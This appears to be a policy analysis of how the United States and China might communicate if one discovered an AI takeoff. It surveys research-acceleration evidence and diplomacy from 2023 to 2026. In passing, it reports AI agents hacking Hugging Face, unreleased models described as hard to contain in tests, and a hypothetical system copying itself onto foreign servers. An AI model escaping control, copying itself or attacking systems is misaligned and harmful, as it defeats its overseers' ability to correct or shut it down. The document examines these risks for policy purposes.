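# Crisis communication between the United States and China over an imminent AI breakthrough

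## What a government would have discovered, and what it could say about it

An intelligence explosion, or takeoff, is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so speed up their own improvement. No company has announced one. It would probably start inside a single firm, on unreleased models, and outsiders might not notice for weeks or months.

The United States and China have the two leading AI industries. If either government learned of a takeoff on its own soil, it would have to decide what to do about the company and what, if anything, to tell the other government. Here, the government that makes the discovery is called the disclosing state, whether or not it discloses anything, and the other government is called its rival.

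The stakes come from where a takeoff might lead. It could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and with it a large military and economic advantage for whoever controlled it. It could also end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct, contain or shut down the system. (Official American usage is looser. Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, so an "SI incident" need not involve anything superhuman.)

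### How AI research could feed on itself

Research at an AI company runs in a cycle. Somebody thinks of a better way to train a model, writes the code, tests it at small scale on the company's chips and reads the results. Ideas that work go into the next large training run, and the new model comes out better than the last. For most of the field's history, people did every step.

AI can take over this cycle piece by piece. It starts by writing code that a researcher has asked for, and later it runs whole experiments overnight. The hardest part to hand over is judging which experiments should get the chips and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Once models can do that too, the company no longer has to wait for its staff, and it can use as many copies of its best AI researcher as it has chips to run.

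The feedback arises because the company can use each new model in its own research as soon as training ends, well before customers see it, and the model then helps to build its successor. Suppose the staff need 12 months for the first improvement, and each new model halves the time the next improvement takes. The first four improvements then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so four generations arrive in under two years, three of them in the last 10.5 months.

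Those numbers are invented, and the halving might well stop. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, a large training run takes time however clever the researcher is, and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A firm whose staff work 1.7 times faster also does not progress 1.7 times faster, because the staff still have to wait for computing time. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and they use the term "superhuman AI researcher" to mark when the human part of the cycle stops mattering. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. All of the forecasters now expect it to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

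### What officials would see first

The evidence would reach officials in pieces, probably similar to those METR collected in a recent investigation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing work that goes into making a model), staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

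The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outside readers cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. A government could demand the unredacted evidence, but it would face the same uncertainty. It would have discovered only a probability, and would have to word anything it told a rival accordingly.

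Internal scores matter because public scores can hide a change in pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue the pace has stayed the same, apart from a single jump, only by leaving out unreleased models. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, which suggests that little of this information routinely reaches the American government.

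A jump in research output is another sign, and officials could in principle measure it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This was a small trial of a single task, but a company that repeated it with each new internal model would have a running record of how much faster its research was going, and an inspector could ask to see that record.

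The wording of company reports also matters. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what is known of the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. An official who relied on the public report would have been less alarmed than one who had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

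Leaks are another source, and ministers in both countries might well learn of a takeoff from a news report. On November 24, 2026, the news outlet Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests.

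### How near the case is

According to the same Axios account, the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. But an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

The most widely cited measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. In the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant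 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The growth rate looks more reliable than the exact task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those timings, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

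Tasks with checkable answers are the easy part of research, however. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees. Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because the data come from inside the laboratories. At a success rate of 80 percent, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times what Google found.

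The sceptics have a real case against the most aggressive dates, but a weaker one against preparing, because AI would have to master the judgment part of the research cycle for a takeoff to begin, and it would do so first in models that no outside tester has seen.

### Where China stands

China's best released models are some months behind the best American ones, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the frontier of the global model race. The comparison excludes both countries' unreleased models. The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a country eight months behind has models that can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

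The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study based on satellite images and public documents, examines the Chinese technology company Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest. It estimates that the site has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and projects that it will remain far behind until at least 2028. American export controls are a large part of the reason, because they limit Huawei's ability to make advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power will be roughly 25 times smaller than that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

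Everlyn and colleagues report a smaller gap, with 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. They count data centers of every kind and measure them by electrical power, but a gigawatt supports less AI computation when the chips are less efficient. The chip figures are therefore a better guide to who could sustain a takeoff.

The disclosing state would more likely be the United States, on present evidence, but the roles could be reversed. A Chinese laboratory might find a training method that needs far fewer chips, or it might obtain an American one. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Beijing would then have more reason than Washington to worry about disclosure, because revealing that a takeoff was possible with the chips it had would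 encourage a rival with many more chips to attempt one too.

### Five things it could do

The government that discovered the takeoff could treat it as a state secret and say nothing. It would tighten security at the company and use the time to study the system or widen its lead. Silence would be easy to maintain until someone, such as the rival's ambassador, asked directly. Officials would then have to refuse to answer or lie.

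The government could report only dangers by sending an incident notification, a factual warning that an AI system has malfunctioned, been stolen or caused danger. Beijing might learn that a rogue AI agent was loose on the internet and which networks to protect, but not how capable the agent was or how quickly its successors were arriving.

The government could privately inform its rival about the takeoff before any accident occurred. A president might tell the other leader that AI now did most of the research at one company, that officials had taken charge of security there, and that they did not know how far the process would go.

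The government could attach an offer to the same news, such as a slowdown if the rival slows down too, visits by inspectors, a share in the resulting medicines and technology, or a promise not to use the system for attack. The rival could then respond to the offer as well as the news, but the disclosing state has to know what it is willing to give up before it makes contact.

Or the government could announce the takeoff publicly. Allies, investors, competing companies and its own voters would find out at the same time as the rival, whose leaders would have to respond in front of their own public.

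A government can move from silence to any of the other options, and from a private disclosure to a public one, but it cannot take back what it has disclosed. This makes silence attractive in the first days, when officials know least, though a leak could end it at any time.

A government deciding what to tell its rival would fear two reactions. The rival might launch a preventive attack, using sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike to stop the other side before it becomes stronger. Much writing on AI calls this preemption, and one school of thought, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Or the rival might start a panicked race, putting money and chips into a takeoff of its own and dropping the safety checks that slow it down.

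A disclosure that lowers the risk of an attack can raise the risk of a race. If the leading state stresses how far ahead it is, its rival may decide that it cannot catch up and that force is its only remedy. If the leading state stresses that its lead is small and the method simple, an attack looks less necessary but a race looks winnable. Saying nothing avoids both problems only until the rival finds out, and the rival must then judge the leading state's intentions without having heard that state explain them.

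All five options also depend on the channels and shared principles that the two governments have set up beforehand. A channel is a way to send a message, such as a telephone line, a named officer on each side or an ambassador. A message is what one government tells the other on a particular day. A shared principle is a statement that both governments have agreed on, such as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can agree on a principle but have no way to report a breach of it, or install a line without agreeing what it is for. Washington and Beijing promised a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026), but a takeoff that is going exactly as its developers intended may not count as an incident.

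## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI since 2023

Washington and Beijing first discussed an emergency line for AI in November 2023 and promised to build one almost three years later. They dropped the idea after one bad meeting and returned to it in 2026, when an American company built a model that alarmed officials in Washington. In between, Biden and Xi agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons. A government facing an AI takeoff could still use that sentence.

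### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of AI. According to a Los Angeles Times article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), these were the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and the Chinese foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the capitals, a "red phone" for AI.

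American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. According to the same article, which draws on four people who attended, the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. An emergency line is hard to design while the two sides disagree about whether the danger is real.

The two teams also had mismatched expertise, with the Americans specializing in technology and the Chinese in relations with the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. China's foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania.

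The channel lapsed when Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and the envoy's position at the State Department ended too. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to staffing. If either government had discovered a takeoff that spring, it would have had no counterpart responsible for AI and would have had to go through an embassy or request a conversation between the leaders.

### The Lima statement

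Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. They affirmed, in Asia Society's wording, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". As the two countries prepared to resume talks in 2026, this was still their only concrete understanding about AI.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the last of many steps. Software can still sort the satellite images, judge whether a radar track is a missile and draft the list of targets that a president sees. The statement also doesn't define human control, so a leader with ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's summary to go on would arguably still count as being in control.

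Neither government can verify that the other is keeping to what the two leaders affirmed in Lima. Doing so would require inspecting the software inside the rival's nuclear command system, and few militaries would let a foreign inspector anywhere near that. The leaders also set up no channel for raising a suspected breach. Their statement doesn't cover AI research, so a company could automate its whole laboratory, and its government could keep quiet about it, without violating the statement.

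The Lima statement could still be useful in the first hours after a disclosure. A rival that learns of a takeoff might fear that the leading state will connect the new system to its nuclear forces, or that the system will gain access to them on its own. A president could reply that humans still control nuclear decisions, as both countries affirmed in Lima, and add that the new system has no link to nuclear command. Both governments have already accepted the principle, so they would not have to negotiate it during a crisis. If they also restated it at every summit, omitting it from a message would alarm the other side, and including it would provide a little information.

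A promise to keep humans in control would prove little by itself, though, because a government could make it without intending to honor it. It also would not address the fear that people will use AI to find the rival's missiles and submarines and destroy them first, since humans would still control every decision in such an attack. China has more reason to worry about this because its arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States.

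### How a hacking model restarted the talks

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily. The US and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI for the next year and a half.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could identify thousands of critical software vulnerabilities, and declined to release it to the public. On May 7, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring developers to prove a new model safe before release, as drug companies must. Another White House official later called talk of an order speculation. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* nevertheless describes Mythos as "apparently a gamechanger" for the administration.

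*Téléphone rouge*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, also traces the renewed talks to hacking. It cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that the cyber operations the best models could complete on their own were doubling in length every five months. The newest models were ahead of even that trend. According to CeSIA, both countries were now willing to discuss keeping the most powerful models out of the wrong hands.

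The Geneva delegations had argued about a danger that nobody had yet seen. AI's hacking ability is easier to discuss, because testers can measure it and both countries run banks and power grids on software full of undiscovered flaws. That probably explains the change more than any new sympathy between the governments does. As a result, the talks resumed over misuse and accidents, and the 2026 agreements still focus on those risks.

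China had to judge the danger without access to Mythos, which Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank, according to reports that Semafor collected. An American takeoff would likewise leave Beijing with alarming news about a system it could not examine.

Some in Washington opposed any channel. Semafor quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, who doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought intellectual property theft was likely. The objection has some force against a dialogue in which experts compare methods, but less against an alert line, because a warning can leave out technical details.

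Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on May 19 and said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. This left the two countries roughly where they had been after the 2023 Woodside summit, where they had also agreed to hold talks on AI.

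The people in charge were different, however. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the first round had followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinated most AI matters. The analysis attributes the change to convenience, since the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable relationship. Quartz (2026) reported in July, citing Reuters, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. The first session was due before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

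Trade negotiators have advantages as messengers because they know one another and have direct access to their leaders. But they also bargain over chips, and Beijing could easily mistake a warning from the official who handles export controls for a negotiating tactic. Neither Bessent nor his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, commands the armed forces, which would have to decide quickly what a takeoff meant for them.

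### The September agreement

Bessent and He met in New York on September 20, 2026. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The stated aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

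Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to a formal dialogue, with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. He named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace, as the risks.

The example under discussion was an attack that summer in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and added that the laboratories were free to slow down their research at any time. A similar attack on a Chinese company would be the clearest case for an alert. Washington could tell Beijing which agents had escaped, what they were doing and how to block them, and Beijing would have good reason to want the warning.

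An AI takeoff that went as its developers intended would involve no runaway agent and no outside attacker. American officials might welcome it, but Chinese officials might see it as the most serious threat to their country's security in decades.

A military near miss may have added urgency. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report of September 18 about an incident in the spring. An American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

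Huxiu compares the dates and suggests that the incident led to the channel. Neither government has made that connection, and the September talks had been in preparation since July, so the news cannot have caused them. But the story shows that a line could be useful for matters unrelated to advanced research. A call to Beijing about the ship might have exposed the error before anyone boarded an aircraft.

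China's commerce ministry confirmed on September 24 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue was part of the eighth round of their trade consultations.

#### What the two leaders said they wanted

Trump and Xi met at the White House on the same day. That morning Trump posted that "super intelligence", meaning AI in general, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports both this post and Xi's remarks hours later, when he stood next to Trump and said he wanted both countries to ensure that the development of AI was "always under human control". According to The Business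 Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Neither remark reliably indicates policy. Trump's Treasury secretary had proposed an alert system to China four days earlier. Xi's words committed Beijing to nothing specific, and as Roytburg observes, they let Beijing appear to be the responsible party during a visit in which Xi's main requests included looser chip controls. They were still a change from Geneva, where Chinese officials had treated the loss of human control as an academic topic.

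Trump's reluctance has to do with competition. He has argued that slowing down would help China catch up with American companies, Sedensky reports. A president who sees that lead as the country's main protection will hesitate to disclose its size to China.

#### The two texts

The White House published its account of the agreement late on September 25, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews reproduces the passages on AI from both accounts, which are nearly identical.

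| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

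Only the name for the technology is likely to cause trouble. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". The State Council kept to "AI". An American official who warns of an "SI incident" may mean a faulty chatbot at a port, but a Chinese duty officer who knows the older meaning of superintelligence could think the message is about a machine far more capable than any human. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a short glossary, but neither government's text mentions one.

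Both texts describe a channel that has yet to be built, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Researchers have proposed more detailed designs for such a channel, but the governments have not said whether they will adopt any.

Bessent's test in New York was whether an incident could affect national security. For a takeoff, that depends on whose security counts. An American government whose takeoff was going as intended would have nothing to report if it considered only the danger to itself, but a great deal to report if the danger to China counted. Huxiu's commentary says the main unsettled point is who decides that a threat is serious and whether one side can set the threshold alone. It also notes that Bessent spoke for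 the American end of the line, while no Chinese agency had clearly taken on the other end.

A vague definition of "incident" lets officials who want to disclose a takeoff call it one, since no agreed rule would forbid that. But it also makes it easier for a government to stay silent, because its rival could not show that it had broken a promise.

Both governments also stated the limits of their agreement. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls the talks with Washington important but insists on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. So the American side agreed to the channel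 as a substitute for the wider rules that the Chinese side wanted it to supplement. An alert line fits both views because it doesn't require either country to limit its research.

At the same summit, the two governments promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Wu. This may be the faster route for anything involving weapons. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. The lapse of the Geneva talks is a good reason to attempt this.

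### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen meetings

Bessent described American aims more fully on November 10, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. He presented the dialogue as Trump's initiative, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

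Testing before release would help with models that companies plan to sell, but it would miss the unreleased models that a takeoff would run on. To cover a takeoff, the two governments' shared methods will have to include models that companies use internally, which are among the companies' most closely guarded secrets.

A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said only that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models.

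Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting, their third of the year, as friendly despite new American restrictions on AI chips that week. In the Chinese account, published in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and again called for AI to remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

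In a television interview the day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described this as one of the main achievements of the trip, and as separate from the competition over AI.

The Shenzhen understanding appears to go much further than Lima, because it covers all major military operations and not just nuclear ones. But its standing is much weaker. Both leaders affirmed the Lima sentence, while the Shenzhen understanding rests on the description of one American official, Bessent. The Chinese account includes Xi's general call for human control but no agreement about military decisions. Bessent's description also changed, from "any military decisions" to major operations only, which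 would leave out many drone strikes and cyberattacks.

The verb is also weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a system's proposed targets at a rate of one every few seconds. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima sentence is still the better one to quote in a message about a takeoff, because Beijing would have trouble denying that it had agreed to it.

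Trump said after the talks that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Eight weeks earlier, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is an aggregator, and the Chinese account mentions no such agreement. BigGo also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling what the word meant.

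The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Reuters, they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply. None of the provisions Reuters describes concerns AI.

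The declaration gives a disclosing state a second agreed sentence that it can repeat, like the first, without giving anything up. It also includes Russia, a third nuclear power. Russia would presumably learn of an American or Chinese takeoff too, but it is not part of the AI channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed. If the dialogue on nuclear risks begins, it would be a natural place for all three governments to discuss what AI might do to the security of each country's weapons.

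### The channel in early December 2026

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither the Chinese account of the leaders' talks in Xiong nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet or who would answer it.

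Until that changes, a government that discovered a takeoff would probably have to improvise. Bessent and He Lifeng could pass on a first message, since they are already in charge of the AI dialogue. But in the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. If Bessent then told He Lifeng in private about an American breakthrough, He Lifeng would have to decide whether it was a warning or a boast.

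The leaders' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026, and trade is likely to take up much of it because tariff cuts are waiting for final approval and a trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027. Neither government has announced a plan for AI there, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, as Stan reports. Progress on the channel is therefore more likely to come from Trump and Xi's meeting than from the summit's joint statement. Useful results would be modest ones, such as a named office at each end, a written list of what counts as an incident, and a date for the first test message.

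## The case for telling the rival early and in private

Supporters of early disclosure think a government should tell its rival about a takeoff within days or weeks of discovering it, while people can still stop the system and before the news leaks. One leader would tell the other that a takeoff had begun, but not how the company had achieved it. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed something similar for the atomic bomb in 1944.

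### Four reasons to speak first

A takeoff that comes to light by accident will look like a bid for dominance. Beijing would have to infer an American president's motives from conduct, and the easiest explanation for months of concealment would be that Washington meant to finish before anyone could object. Beijing would also have reason to doubt any later reassurance from a government it had just caught hiding something. A president who tells Beijing first gives up some of the advantage of surprise, which a president planning an attack would be reluctant to do.

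Loss of control would hurt both countries, so the rival would have a reason to help, and some of the help needed could come only from the rival. If an American system copied itself onto servers in China, Beijing would have to order the operators to shut those servers down. Chinese officials who knew what was happening would also be less likely to mistake a runaway program for an American cyberattack. The argument is much weaker if the developers control their system, because Washington would not share Beijing's fear of an obedient American superintelligence.

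A government cannot ask its rival to slow down without explaining why. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead and its government wants to spend those months on safety tests. If the rival keeps working at full speed, the lead will be gone by the time the tests end, so the government could slow down more safely if the rival did too.

Early notice also leaves time to think. In the invented example above, a rival who hears after the first improvement has ten and a half months before the fourth arrives, while one who hears after the third has about six weeks, hardly enough to find out whether the news is true.

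Each of these reasons can fail separately. If the secret would never come out, concealing it would not damage trust. If the leading government does not intend to slow down, disclosure cannot produce an agreed slowdown. The extra months help only if the rival spends them thinking, and it could just as easily spend them preparing sabotage. Shared danger is the only reason likely to persuade a government that expects to keep its secret and win the race, and most people who make the case today start with it.

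### Who makes the case today

In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to present "the American case" on loss of control over AI. They went as private researchers, though Kelly had worked on cybersecurity at the White House and Beall on AI strategy at the Pentagon. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, and Elmgren explained how several layers of monitoring might keep an advanced system under control. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting signs of lost control before they become a crisis. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue and that cooperating on such risks was not a concession.

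They were asking for talks about a type of risk, which is a smaller request than asking a president to reveal a particular takeoff. But Kelly's method would make such a disclosure easier to understand. If both governments had already agreed on a list of warning signs, one could tell the other which signs it had seen, with little explanation. Private researchers cannot make that agreement themselves. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, an essay published by Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, describes unofficial talks as valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments.

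The economic policy writer James Pethokoukis reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (2025). He opposed a pause and wanted American companies to keep pushing forward, but he argued that America should already be talking with China about what would happen after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks). He thought each power needed to learn what the other believed AGI would do and how the other might act once it arrived.

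Pethokoukis took this lesson from James Schlesinger, a Cold War strategist who criticized American analysts for assuming the Soviets thought like Americans. The analysts expected Moscow to build large fleets of long-range bombers and missiles. Soviet planners, with the German invasion of 1941 in mind, put more into shorter-range weapons for a war in Europe. A message about a takeoff could go wrong in the same way if it offered the reassurances its senders would want to hear.

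Pethokoukis also quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance considered whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His doubt is an argument for talking to China first, although he did not draw that conclusion.

Other writers think both governments now accept that they share the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", and suggested starting with how to test models for them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds the major powers converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control matters most for a takeoff, but it is the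 most debated of the four and the hardest to define, so agreement on it is weakest.

### How Beijing describes the danger

The best evidence that Beijing's view has changed since the Geneva talks is an article in the November 16, 2026 issue of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qing added that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can contain them alone.

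Qing also gives an example that favours prompt disclosure. Flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and Qing blames the slow response partly on conflicting rules and a failure to share information. On November 27 the journal's website republished the passage on dangers as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

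It is less clear how strong the essay is as evidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy, and Qing does not ask anyone to slow down. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发, the usual translation of "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

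Qing's practical advice would not lead to a call about a takeoff either. The essay recommends building trust through low-sensitivity topics such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and a takeoff is about as sensitive as any topic the two governments could discuss. The essay also blames unilateral export controls for eroding the confidence that joint risk assessment would need.

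Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026) that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for all of humanity would.

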